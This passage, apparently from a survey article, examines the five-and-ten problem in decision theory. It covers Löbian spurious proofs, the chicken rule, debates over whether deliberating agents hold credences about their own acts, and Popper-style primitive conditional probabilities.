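The same reader proposed funding new traders to bet that each action has at least some small probability, to make the rich trader lose its wealth. According to a reply, this would not work because it changes only the market's expectations. The rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes, which is the reasoning behind epsilon-exploration.

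### When the agent relies on proofs

The best-known version of the five-and-ten problem doesn't use probabilities, and its agent doesn't start out certain of anything. Demski and Garrabrant's programs for the agent and its universe work as follows.

```
Agent A:
    for a fixed time, look for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and
         if A returns 10 then U returns y"
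        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if one of the proofs has x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

Universe U:
    if A returns 10, return 10
    if A returns 5, return 5
```

The agent searches for a proof that the $5 is better, and takes the $10 if it doesn't find one. If it searches for long enough, it always finds a proof and takes the $5, even though the $5 is not better.

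The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. If □P means "P is provable", then by this theorem any proof system that can prove □P → P can also prove P. This is surprising because □P → P seems to mean only that P is true if the system proves it, and one might expect a system to be able to prove that for every sentence P.

Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The argument is as follows.

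1. The universe program returns 5 if the agent returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
2. Suppose that P is provable. Then, if the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof in which x is 5 and y is 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. An agent that returns 5 doesn't return 10. The second half of P, "if A returns 10 then U returns 0", therefore has a false antecedent. In standard logic, a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
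4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning used only the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out as well, and it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, but it contains no error. The sentence P is true because the agent takes the $5. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* attributes the fault to the agent's rule, which amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I will take the $5". By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove it follows such a rule can also prove that it will take the $5, and so it does.

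This form of Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but the agent stops searching at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded version, based on work by Andrew Critch, that covers searches of limited size once the limit is large enough. It applies the theorem to a program that plays against a copy of itself and cooperates if it can prove that the copy will cooperate. Both programs find such a proof and cooperate. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof can therefore lead to a good or bad result, depending on the program's rule.

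Checking the proof more carefully would not help the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post that credits Fallenstein with first raising the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and acts on it only if it is valid. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations.) A malicious supplier can still mislead this agent by sending a proof that is both valid and spurious.

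### How the two failures differ

An agent that relies on proofs can go wrong because logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its first part is false. Once the system proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, it can also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing", "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and any other sentence that begins the same way. In his 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev observes that in a deterministic universe it is equally true that a different choice would have made Santa appear. The agent can therefore prove conflicting values for the $10, and it acts on whichever it finds first.

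EDT calculates the value of taking the $10 from a ratio of probabilities. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, that ratio is 0/0, which leaves the value unconstrained. Something outside the theory must then supply the low value for the $10, such as a stored number, an arbitrary answer from an oracle or a rich trader. If the agent instead uses the conditional of standard logic, the low value comes from a valid proof.

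The outcomes also differ. EDT with a stored value of 0 has two self-confirming beliefs, so the agent could have believed that it would take the $10, and then taken it. Demski and Garrabrant's agent must take the $5 if it has enough time to search. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, nevertheless treats the two failures as counterparts, and says that when an agent reasons with probabilities, the problem of spurious proofs becomes the problem of conditioning on statements of probability 0. In both cases the agent knows too much about its own action to learn anything from supposing that it acts differently.

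### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheat slightly in their example. Their agent takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 if it doesn't, and it favors the $5 only because of this asymmetry. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what the two actions lead to, then take the better action. If it looked at short proofs first, it would take the $10, since it is very easy to prove that each note pays its face value. But spurious proofs can be short as well, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If someone replaced the universe program with a convoluted one that provably does the same thing, the shortest proof could be a spurious one that avoids the convolutions.

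Benson-Tilsen works out how the order matters for an agent with a halting oracle, which tells it whether any given sentence is provable. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The agent also knows the order in which it will check these sentences.

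Benson-Tilsen proves that the choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff the agent tries first for each action. It follows that, when ties go to the $10 note, the agent takes the $5 if the first payoff it tries for the $10 note is below both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 note. Otherwise it takes the $10.

| First payoff tried for the $5 note | First payoff tried for the $10 note | The agent takes |
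|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the $5 |
| 0 | 0 | the $10 |
| 5 | 10 | the $10 |

In the first row, the agent can reason that if it provably won't take the $10, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is provable, so it will assign a value of 0 to taking the $10 and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, it then provably won't take the $10. The rows differ only in the order of the agent's questions.

### Playing chicken with the universe

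The standard patch for agents that rely on proofs is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will not take some action immediately takes that action. Slepnev published the rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov says he had worked it out earlier that year, and Slepnev confirms this. The name comes from the idea that the agent plays chicken with the universe by threatening to make its own proof system wrong if the system ever proves that it will not take some action.

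Slepnev shows that the chicken rule works in Newcomb's problem, and the same argument applies to the banknotes. Suppose the proof system proved "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing". It can also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" from the universe program. Together these imply that the agent does not take the $10. But then the chicken rule makes the agent take it, so the system has proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore never proves the spurious sentence. The agent is left with the correct payoffs for both notes and takes the $10.

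Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with this rule, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that it would keep the rule if it could edit its own source code. But he finds no real alternative for the agents he studies. If the designer knows nothing beyond the possible actions and payoffs, the only search order that guarantees the best result is to try the highest possible payoff first for every action. He regards this as a form of the chicken rule, because any action that the agent could prove it won't take would appear on its list with the highest possible payoff.

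Some researchers think the explicit rule is unnecessary. A commenter on Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* says that agents with a halting oracle don't need it, and neither do agents described in modal logic (here, a logic for reasoning about what is provable). The commenter concludes that the problem may lie in approximating an ideal reasoner with limited computing power, rather than in the ideal itself.

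Benson-Tilsen's result suggests that the order of the search could protect an agent without an explicit rule to defy predictions. Suppose the agent tries the value 10 first for both notes. It can prove that taking the $10 note gets it $10, so it writes down 10 for that note. It could then take the $5 only if it had also proved "if I take the $5, I get $10". But it would then get $5, so the system would have proved a falsehood.

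A similar move for EDT would fill the gap in the formula with an enormous number instead of 0, so that the agent immediately takes any action to which it gives probability 0. An agent certain that it will take the $5 would then take the $10, but an agent certain that it will take the $10 would take the $5. No agent of this kind could be both certain of its action and right about it, so the rule helps only if it keeps the agent from becoming certain. Benson-Tilsen doubts that it would keep the probabilities far from 0. He writes that in a framework for probabilities over logical theories that Paul Christiano and others developed, the rule may only force the untaken actions to have infinitesimal probability, which is smaller than any ordinary positive number.

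A comment under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes a mixed design: the agent compares conditional expected utilities, as EDT does, but takes a different action if it ever proves which one it will take. If its proof system is sound, the agent can never prove its choice in advance, so it can assign a nonzero probability to taking each note and avoid dividing by 0. The commenter acknowledges assuming that the agent can handle logical uncertainty well.

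The comment also explains why such an agent would give any probability to taking the $5 when the $10 is obviously better. By Löb's theorem, the agent can't prove that its proof system is sound. If the system were unsound, it might prove in advance that the agent takes the $10, and the agent would then take the $5. Taylor describes a similar feature of the modal version of updateless decision theory. There, the agent values an action it won't take by considering models in which false statements, such as "arithmetic is inconsistent", are true.

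## Denying that a deliberating agent has credences about its own options

The chicken rule prevents an agent from proving what it will do, because the agent would act contrary to any such proof. Some philosophers think an agent needs no such rule, because nobody can deliberate about an action and predict it at the same time. Isaac Levi summed up this view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". If he is right, the agent facing the two banknotes cannot be certain, while it is still choosing, that it will take the $5, so the calculation that led to 0/0 never starts.

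Most defenders of the view apply it only to the choice at hand. They allow an agent to have credences about other people's choices and its own future choices.

### Two versions of the thesis

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, doubts that deliberation excludes self-prediction and distinguishes two versions of the claim that it does. The weak thesis is that an agent does not assign credence 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among. The strong thesis is that it assigns those options no credences at all.

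The weak thesis would be enough to solve the problem for EDT without any other change to the theory, because an agent that gives any positive credence to taking the $10 values that option correctly and takes it. Rabinowicz lists Jeffrey among the philosophers who have held some version of the weak thesis.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, calls Rabinowicz's wording of the weak thesis false. He first objects, in what he admits is a quibble, that a deliberating agent can give credence 1 to the prediction that it will choose one or another of its options. His more important objection is that credence 1 differs from absolute certainty. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but it remains possible that it does not. Levi's own version of the weak thesis requires a deliberating agent to treat each option as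 a serious possibility, meaning one consistent with everything the agent fully believes, but allows the agent to give an option probability 0.

Levi's weak thesis still allows the 0/0. An agent could regard taking the $10 as a serious possibility but give it probability 0, which leaves that option's value undefined. It is hard to see why an agent with only two options would do this, since the natural examples involve infinitely many possibilities. Levi excludes the case by also accepting the strong thesis.

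### Choosing without act credences

Under the strong thesis, the agent has no credence in taking the $10 note, so the ratio formula has no denominator. The gap also spreads to everything that depends on the choice. Let A be "the agent takes the $10 note" and E be "the agent gets $10". The laws of probability imply that

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not A)]

Let A be taking the $10 note and E be getting $10. If the agent is sure of getting whichever note it takes, P(E|A) is 1 and P(E|not A) is 0, so P(A) = P(E). A credence of 0.3 in getting $10 would then give the agent a credence of 0.3 in taking the $10 note. Under the strong thesis, the agent can't have a credence about which note it will take, so it can't have one about how much money it will get either.

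Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis partly because of such gaps. Suppose a man is deciding whether to go on holiday to Italy or Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Hájek points out that if the thesis is true, the man can't have any credence about whether his wife will worry.

EDT can still apply without these credences if the agent keeps its conditional credences. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could lack a credence about whether it will take the $10 note and still be certain of getting $10 if it does. He requires only that someone could fill in the missing credences consistently. Here any positive credence in taking the note would work, because the ratio that gives the conditional credence would always be 1. Keeping conditional credences would also restore the difference between the agent that trusts the $10 note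 and the agent that thinks it worthless, since the first has a conditional credence of 1 in getting $10 and the second has 0.

Rabinowicz warns that conditional credences can reintroduce act credences. The student deciding whether to study already has a credence in passing given each choice. If she also has a credence that she studied given that she passes, and another given that she fails, she can calculate her credence in studying from these four numbers. But EDT needs only the first pair, so she can do without the second. In the banknote problem, even all four would not determine the act credence, because they imply only that taking the $10 is as probable as getting $10.

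Levi agrees that this kind of expected utility theory survives, but he thinks Jeffrey's own theory does not, because it assigns probabilities to actions along with all other propositions. He also concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. Its usual description gives the probability of each choice given that the predictor expected it. Deriving the probability of each prediction given each choice requires unconditional probabilities for the predictions, and these imply credences about the agent's own acts. An evidentialist could avoid Levi's conclusion by starting with the probability of each prediction given each choice.

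Evidentialists disagree about the thesis. Huw Price, an evidentialist, supports a version of it in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019). Liu and Price count Arif Ahmed, another evidentialist, among its critics because of his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. An evidentialist who rejects the thesis can keep both act credences and the ratio formula, but needs some other way to avoid a credence of 0. One who accepts the strong thesis needs conditional credences that do not come from the ratio formula. Liu and Price note that Frank Ramsey allowed for these in 1929, when he wrote that one can believe q to some degree given p without any definite degree of belief in p.

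### Betting on one's own choice

The oldest arguments for the strong thesis come from Spohn and Levi, and rely on a link between credences and bets. Suppose an agent is equally willing to buy or sell a bet that costs $90 and pays $200 if some statement is true. The agent's betting rate for the statement is 90/200, or 0.45, and on this approach its credence is also 0.45. Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument as follows.

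1. An agent's credence in a statement is its betting rate for that statement.
2. An agent will buy a bet on one of its own options if the net gain (the payout minus the price) would make that option the best one, and otherwise will not.
3. Two bets can have the same ratio of price to payout but different net gains.
4. The agent's willingness to bet on its own option therefore does not depend on the ratio, so it has no betting rate for the option and no credence in it.

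In the banknote problem, suppose someone offers the agent a bet that it will take the $5 note. Without the bet, the agent can get at most $10.

| Price of the bet | Payout | Price / payout | Net gain | Total from winning the bet and taking the $5 | Does the agent buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $18 | 2/3 | $6 | $11 | Yes |
| $4 | $6 | 2/3 | $2 | $7 | No |

The agent accepts one bet and refuses the other, although a credence would have to give the same verdict on both.

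Rabinowicz replies that the second premise assumes too much, because buying the $12 bet makes sense only if the agent is confident that it will then take the $5. To be certain of this, it would have to be certain of its own rationality and therefore of its own action, which the weak thesis rules out.

Rabinowicz then builds a better version of the argument, which does not need that certainty. The offer of a good enough bet makes the agent more likely to take the $5, so we can't infer the credence it had beforehand from its response to the offer. Rabinowicz accepts that an agent therefore has no betting rates for its current options, but he concludes that it can have credences in them without corresponding betting rates. In a 2002 paper that Liu and Price quote, Joyce likewise says that act credences are difficult to measure this way, but not incoherent.

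Rabinowicz describes a bet that could measure these credences in principle. The agent agrees to a price and a payout before it learns whether it will have to buy or sell the bet, so the agreement gives it no reason to favour either note. If it has no idea which side it will get, and judges the agreement by the worse of the two expected results, it will accept only when the ratio of price to payout equals its credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, so the method would seldom work in practice.

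The betting argument is weakest for agents whose credences someone can inspect directly. In Garrabrant's example, the agent's credence that it will output 10 is a price in a market, and that price exists whether or not anyone offers the agent a bet. A defender of the strong thesis could reply that this number is not a credence, but the agent still uses it in the ratio formula.

### An option that the agent is certain not to take

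Levi uses bets differently, to argue that a rational agent with act credences would have no real choices left. Here is his argument applied to the banknotes.

1. The agent's credence in taking the $10 is its betting rate for taking the $10.
2. If someone offers it a bet on taking the $10, it has four options, because it can combine either note with either buying or refusing the bet. Taking the $10 and buying the bet is at least as good as any other combination, even if the bet costs as much as it pays.
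3. Its betting rate for taking the $10 is therefore 1, so it is certain that it will take the $10 and not the $5.
4. Something an agent is certain not to do is not one of its options.
5. Taking the $10 is therefore its only option. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out.
6. Principles of rational choice do sometimes rule options out, so a deliberating agent should not have act credences.

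For example, an agent that pays $3 for a bet worth $3 and takes the $10 ends up with $10. If it refuses the bet and takes the $5, it ends up with $5. Levi stresses that he is not accusing an agent with act credences of inconsistency. He allows that an agent could have them, so long as it never uses them to calculate expected values. This condition still rules out EDT's ratio formula, which has the act credence as its denominator.

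Rabinowicz objects to the step from the second premise to the third. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate together, but unwilling to accelerate if she has any doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, an agent may be willing to take the $10 and buy a worthless bet on doing so, but unwilling to buy the bet by itself. Rabinowicz thinks only willingness to buy the bet by itself reveals a credence. Levi answers that an agent that considers the bet by itself no longer treats the choice of note as its own to make, and so is not deliberating about it.

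Hájek also objects that a rational agent need not be certain that it is rational, or that it will remain so until it acts. Even if it is certain that it will choose rationally, it may not yet know which choice is rational, and may be deliberating to find out. He thinks Levi's use of "option" is misleading, because a diner who is certain she will order the red wine is still able to order the white.

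Hájek's last point matters most in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that is certain of taking the $5 is still able to take the $10, and would still do better to take it. Under Levi's fourth premise, the $10 would not be one of the agent's options, and only the $5 would be left.

Rabinowicz suggests a less controversial rule, under which an action is not an option if the agent believes it would not take that action even after considering it. He notes that someone may be sure she won't do something only because she doesn't expect to think about it, and still believe she would do it if she thought about it seriously. The agent's certainty that it will take the $5 could be of this kind. It will take the $5 because it has no expected value for taking the $10, and it would take the $10 if it had one.

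Levi's argument also starts with an agent that already prefers the $10. An agent that follows EDT and is certain of taking the $5 has no such preference, because EDT leaves the value of taking the $10 undefined. The argument therefore can't show that this agent should have been certain of taking the $10, or that it should give up its act credences, unless the agent has a preference for the $10 that comes from something other than the ratio formula.

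### Whether act credences have a use

Spohn's simpler argument is that a decision-maker chooses the action she likes best, however probable it is, so there is no reason to assign it a probability. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn thinks this argument is what makes the strong thesis intuitively appealing.

Spohn is nearly right about the banknote calculation, because the credence in the act cancels out. That credence matters only when it is 0, which makes the calculation impossible.

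Rabinowicz replies first that Spohn must show that act credences are harmful, not just useless. A person may have had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today. She gains no new evidence against it by starting to deliberate, so Rabinowicz asks why she should discard her credence. Rabinowicz does not consider the reason illustrated by the five-and-ten problem, which is that if yesterday's evidence made her certain, EDT cannot value her other options until she discards that certainty.

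He also thinks act credences can save effort, since an agent need not spend much time on an unattractive option that it will probably not choose. This is sensible for people with many options, but in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that ignored the $10 because it did not expect to take it could wrongly take the $5 and so confirm its expectation.

Finally, act credences can explain why some decisions are unstable. In Death in Damascus, a man can go to either of two cities, and Death, a good predictor, waits in the one where he expects the man to be. As the man leans toward one city, he becomes more confident that he will go there, and therefore that Death is there, which makes the other city more attractive. Spohn replied privately to Rabinowicz that a theory of how people deliberate is entirely different from a theory of which choice is rational.

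Joyce finds another use for act credences. According to Liu and Price, he thinks an agent needs them to understand its actions as the effects of its own decisions. But he agrees with Spohn that they should play no part in justifying an action. He says they are safe as long as an action's probability isn't used to calculate any action's expected utility. CDT, which Joyce defends, meets this condition, but EDT with the ratio formula doesn't, so his defence of act credences doesn't extend to it.

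### What "credence" and "intention" mean

Liu and Price argue that much of this dispute is about words. Ramsey defined an agent's credences by the gambles it would accept. Liu and Price compare his model to a bank of switches, each of which the agent turns on or off by accepting or refusing a gamble. The pattern of switches reveals the agent's credences about the world. A gamble on the position of one switch reveals nothing further, because it only adds a reward for setting that switch one way. On Ramsey's definition, then, an agent has no credences about its current options.

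A different definition gives the opposite result. Suppose the agent carries a phone whose digital assistant predicts the agent's choices from the agent's past behaviour. If we count the assistant's credences as the agent's, then the agent has act credences. Liu and Price think that neither definition is simply correct, and that people who argue about the thesis without choosing one may be arguing about different claims.

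Liu and Price make the same diagnosis of Joyce's disagreement with Levi. Joyce treats an intention as partly a belief about what one will do. As an agent deliberates, it becomes more confident that it will decide on the option that looks better, and it has decided once it is certain. These beliefs are self-fulfilling, so the agent's growing confidence is itself evidence for them. Ramsey kept intentions and beliefs apart, so on his account the agent forms a belief about its action only after it forms the intention. They think the two accounts describe the same process in different terms.

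Liu and Price find the real agreement in a principle that Joyce calls the evidential autonomy thesis, which says that a deliberating agent that regards itself as free need not base its beliefs about its current choice on its earlier evidence about what it will do. They would go further and say that it cannot do so while it deliberates. They compare this to a feature of ordinary belief. A woman who is asked whether she believes it is raining considers whether it is raining, rather than examining her own mind for evidence. If she is asked what she is going to do, she likewise considers what would be best to do. Vavova, commenting on Hájek's paper, describes the whole crowding-out view in similar terms, as a claim about which evidence and predictions a deliberating agent may take into account.

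Evidential autonomy would let an agent that has taken the $5 a thousand times set its record aside, give both notes some credence, and find that the $10 is better. But Joyce's version permits this without requiring it. An agent that stays certain of taking the $5 also has a self-fulfilling belief, and its choice gives it all the evidence it needs for that belief. Joyce expects deliberation to raise the agent's confidence in the more desirable option, but under EDT the certain agent cannot tell which option that is. Liu and Price's stronger version would require the agent to set its record aside.

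Hájek also objects to any view on which credences disappear during deliberation, because Bayesian agents are supposed to change their credences by conditioning on evidence, and starting to deliberate is not evidence. Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that gaps in an agent's credences are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now pacing in the garden. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she has not yet reached a new figure.

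The comparison with Marple helps more with an agent that is still working out which note to take than with one that already has a firm answer. Marple's old credence is out of date because she has relevant evidence to consider, but the certain agent has nothing comparable that would change its mind.

### A program that can derive its own output

Suppose a program has to choose between the notes and, before comparing them, can derive from its own code that it will return 5. A defender of the crowding-out thesis could say that this is impossible, that it is irrational, or that the program is no longer deliberating.

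A commenter in a 2012 forum discussion came close to the first answer. The commenter took the five-and-ten problem as a proof that an agent cannot be certain, while it is choosing, that it will choose optimally, because this certainty leads to a contradiction. An example is the conclusion in the LessWrong entry that the $5 must be more than the $10. The commenter added that an agent would never finish deciding if it tried to simulate its own decision process as part of that process.

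The contradiction doesn't show that such certainty is impossible, because it arises only when the agent supposes something it is certain won't happen. An agent with a stored value of 0 can be certain that it will take the $10, take it, and be right. A program can also learn its own output without simulating itself step by step. Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches for proofs, and the proof system proves that the agent returns 5. The chicken rule makes such a proof impossible if the proof system is sound, but a program follows that rule only if someone designed it to.

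Under textbook probability theory, an agent that is certain of its own code and input must also be certain of its output. According to the weak thesis, this certainty is irrational while the agent deliberates. An ideal agent with full knowledge of itself therefore cannot meet both requirements.

Evidential autonomy doesn't settle the conflict. A thousand earlier choices are fallible evidence about the next one, so the agent could still break the pattern. But a correct derivation from the agent's code rules out any other choice, because it already accounts for any belief the program will form about itself and any decision to ignore the derivation.

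The third answer fits an ideal agent best. Hájek says that if an agent sees immediately which options are rational, it has nothing to deliberate about, so "rationality crowds out deliberation". He cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who thinks an agent that knows all the consequences of what it knows doesn't need to deliberate. But the program still has to return a number. If it derives that it will return 5 and then stops evaluating the notes, it takes the $5, whether or not we say it was deliberating.

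Hájek also imagines someone who has credences about what a certain agent will choose, and then discovers that she is that agent. He finds it odd that her credences should vanish at that point. A program could be in this position if it analysed some code, worked out that the code returned 5, and then learned that the code was its own. Liu and Price reply that the discovery does displace her earlier beliefs about the choice while she is deliberating. This may happen in humans without effort, but a programmer would have to design a program to do it.

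An agent could be built to fit a version of the thesis that Rabinowicz finds more plausible than a flat ban on self-prediction, in which one part of the mind can predict the choice but the part that makes the choice has no access to the prediction. Rabinowicz asks why the mind would need such a barrier if predictions do no harm. An agent that uses the ratio formula clearly needs one, because the formula leaves conditional probabilities undefined for any option the agent is certain it won't take.

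The barrier would have to hide more than the statement "the program returns 5". If the part that chooses knew the code and could reason well, it could rederive the output. It could also recover the prediction from a credence about how much money it will receive. With all of this hidden, the part that chooses would have no credences about its own acts, so it could value the two notes only if it had conditional credences that it did not calculate with the ratio formula.

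## Taking conditional probability as basic

An agent can be certain that it will take the $5 and still have a view about what it would get if it took the $10. The ratio formula can't represent that view, but a primitive conditional probability can, because the agent has it without calculating it from anything else. Taking conditional probability as basic therefore gives up the ratio formula, the second of the four premises, and keeps the agent's certainty, so it doesn't matter here whether deliberation crowds out prediction.

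### Hájek's case against the ratio

Many textbooks define conditional probability by the ratio formula. If they are right, probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero do not exist, so there is no missing value to supply. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) replies that anyone may use P(A|B) as shorthand for a ratio, but that "the probability of A given B" is an ordinary idea, much older than the formula, and that theories of learning and decision rely on it. The formula is an attempt to analyse that idea and could be wrong.

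One of Hájek's examples is a die. A person gives credence 1/2 to its landing odd, learns that it did land odd, and conditions on this. Her credence that it landed even is now 0, so the ratio formula gives no value for the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even. Hájek thinks this probability is obviously 1. Anyone who conditions on evidence gives credence 0 to its being false, so a defender of the formula who replied that rational people never give credence 0 to anything possible would have to call ordinary learning irrational. Hájek adds that an omniscient being would also count as irrational, since it would be certain which possible world is actual. An agent that knows its own code and its surroundings has a limited form of this certainty.

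In other examples, the unconditional credences are missing. The probability of heads given that someone called Joe tosses a fair coin is 1/2, although we have no idea who Joe is or how likely he is to toss it. One might object that we can know a ratio without knowing its terms, since two children who balance on a seesaw must weigh the same even if we don't know their weights. Hájek answers that the children do have weights, whereas we may have no credence about Joe.

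He concludes that the ratio formula is a constraint on conditional probability. Whenever the agent has definite credences in B and in "A and B", and its credence in B is above 0, its credence in A given B must equal its credence in "A and B" divided by its credence in B. In other cases the formula doesn't apply. Unconditional probability is then defined in terms of conditional probability, as the probability of A given something necessarily true.

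Hájek makes a good case against defining conditional probability as a ratio, but EDT needs more than his clearest examples provide. The counterpart of his die example is the probability that the agent takes the $10, given that it takes the $10. That probability is 1, but the agent can't infer from this how much money it gets.

### The axioms

According to Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (2018), Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti were the first to formally treat conditional probability as basic, in the 1930s. The usual axioms are essentially those that Alfréd Rényi published in 1955. They start with a set of possible worlds and identify each statement with the set of worlds in which it is true. Some of these sets serve as conditions. For any condition B, the probabilities P(A|B) lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy three rules.

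1. P(B|B) = 1.
2. If A and C cannot both be true, then P(A or C|B) = P(A|B) + P(C|B).
3. If A implies B, and B implies another condition C, then P(A|C) = P(A|B) × P(B|C).

A structure that follows these rules is a conditional probability space. The empty set, which corresponds to a contradiction, is never a condition. A Popper space also requires that if B is a condition, then so is every weaker statement that has a probability, and so is "A and B" whenever P(A|B) is above 0. Philosophers call the probabilities in a Popper space a Popper function.

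The third rule contains what was right about the ratio formula. Let A be "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10", let B be "the agent takes the $10", and let C be true in every world. The rule becomes

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B)

If P(B) is above 0, dividing both sides of P(A and B) = P(A|B)P(B) by P(B) gives the ratio formula. If P(B) is 0, as it is when B is taking the $10 and the agent is certain of taking the $5, the equation holds for any value of P(A|B).

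The axioms don't guarantee that taking the $10 has a value. In some Popper spaces, the only conditions are statements of positive probability, so that value is still undefined. EDT needs the further assumption that an agent can condition on each of its options. Easwaran likewise writes in *Conditional Probabilities* that the conditional probabilities relevant to decision theory must be defined for every state of the world given every possible action.

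### The banknotes worked three ways

The axioms' implications for the banknotes depend on which worlds the agent considers possible. The three calculations below are new applications of the axioms and don't come from the works cited.

**(a) The $10 note might be worthless.** Suppose there are three possible worlds. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5, takes the $10 and gets $10, or takes the $10 and gets nothing. The table compares the trusting agent and the suspicious agent from earlier with a third agent that is unsure whether the note is worthless. All three agents are certain that they will take the $5 and get $5.

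| | Trusting agent | Unsure agent | Suspicious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credence in taking the $5 and getting $5** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Credence in getting $10, given that it takes the $10** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Credence in getting nothing, given that it takes the $10** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Value of taking the $10** | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Each column satisfies the axioms, and other columns could give any value from 0 to 10. The agents have the same unconditional credences, but under EDT the trusting agent should now take the $10 and the suspicious agent should take the $5.

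The suspicious agent is no better off than an agent with a stored value of 0. Taking conditional probability as basic gives EDT a value for the $10 note where it was previously undefined, but that value may be wrong.

The trusting agent takes the $10, which it was certain it would not do. Ordinary conditioning is undefined for events of probability 0, but this agent can adopt the credences it already had conditional on taking the $10.

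**(b) The payoff rule holds in every world.** If the agent always gets the note it takes, there are only two worlds. "The agent takes the $10" and "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" are true in the same world, so they are the same set of worlds. By the first axiom, the probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the $10 is 1, so the value of taking it is 10. No other Popper function is possible, provided the agent can condition on taking the $10.

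By the same reasoning, an agent that is certain it will take the $10 values the $5 at 5, so it takes the $10 and its belief is correct. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 also takes the $10, so that belief is no longer self-confirming.

Credence 1 in the payoff rule would not be enough. In case (a), even the suspicious agent is certain that it will get the value of whichever note it takes, because it is certain that it will take the $5 and get $5. Halpern distinguishes weak belief, which has probability 1 given every condition of positive probability, from strong belief, which has probability 1 given every condition. The suspicious agent believes the payoff rule only weakly, while the agent in case (b) believes it strongly.

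The trusting agent is in between. It would give up the payoff rule if it took the $10 and got nothing, but it keeps it under any supposition consistent with the rule. Halpern reports that several groups of researchers have defined notions of belief that match this or come close. One group describes such an agent as "assuming" the statement it believes. In the three-world case, an agent that assumes the payoff rule in this sense will value the $10 correctly.

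**(c) The agent's output is a logical truth.** Suppose the agent knows its own code, the code returns 5, and the agent considers only worlds in which mathematics is true. Then it considers no world in which it takes the $10. In Levi's terms, taking the $10 was a serious possibility with probability 0 in the first two cases, but here it is not a serious possibility. The condition is the empty set, which Rényi's axioms exclude, so the value is again undefined.

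Popper's own approach allows contradictions as conditions, but this doesn't help. It relies on a multiplication axiom, which Hájek quotes:

P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C)

Let B and C both be the contradiction X, and let A be any statement. "A and X" is a contradiction too, so it is the same empty set as X. The axiom then reduces to P(X|X) = P(A|X) × P(X|X). If P(X|X) is 1, as it is for every other condition, then P(A|X) is 1. Every statement is then certain given a contradiction, so the rule for adding probabilities cannot hold there.

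Given that it takes the $10, this agent is certain that it gets $10, that it gets $5 and that it gets nothing. EDT's formula therefore gives taking the $10 a value of 10 + 5 + 0 = 15. Burning both notes also has a value of 15, because it is just as impossible for this program. If the code returned 10 instead, taking the $5 would be worth 15 and taking the $10 only 10. No program could choose by this calculation after correctly deriving its own output.

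One could add worlds in which the program returns something it does not in fact return. The condition would no longer be empty, and the agent would be back in case (a) or (b). But the axioms for conditional probability don't determine what else is true in those worlds, so someone would have to decide. Demski and Garrabrant think embedded agents need this kind of "counterlogical" reasoning.

### What could settle the value

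In case (a), the agent needs some further reason to trust the note. The most natural one is that its choice has nothing to do with whether the note is genuine. Even if the agent is certain that the note is genuine, the axioms allow it to be certain that the note is worthless given that the agent takes it. But this would be an odd combination of beliefs, since the note was printed years ago.

On Halpern's definition for Popper spaces, taking the $10 note is independent of the note's being genuine if supposing that the agent takes it leaves the probability that it is genuine unchanged. In that case, the agent's credence that the note is genuine stays at 1 given that the agent takes it, so the value of taking it is 10. Hájek appeals to a similar judgement when he says that a fair coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads given that some continuous quantity has an exact value, although that condition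 has probability 0.

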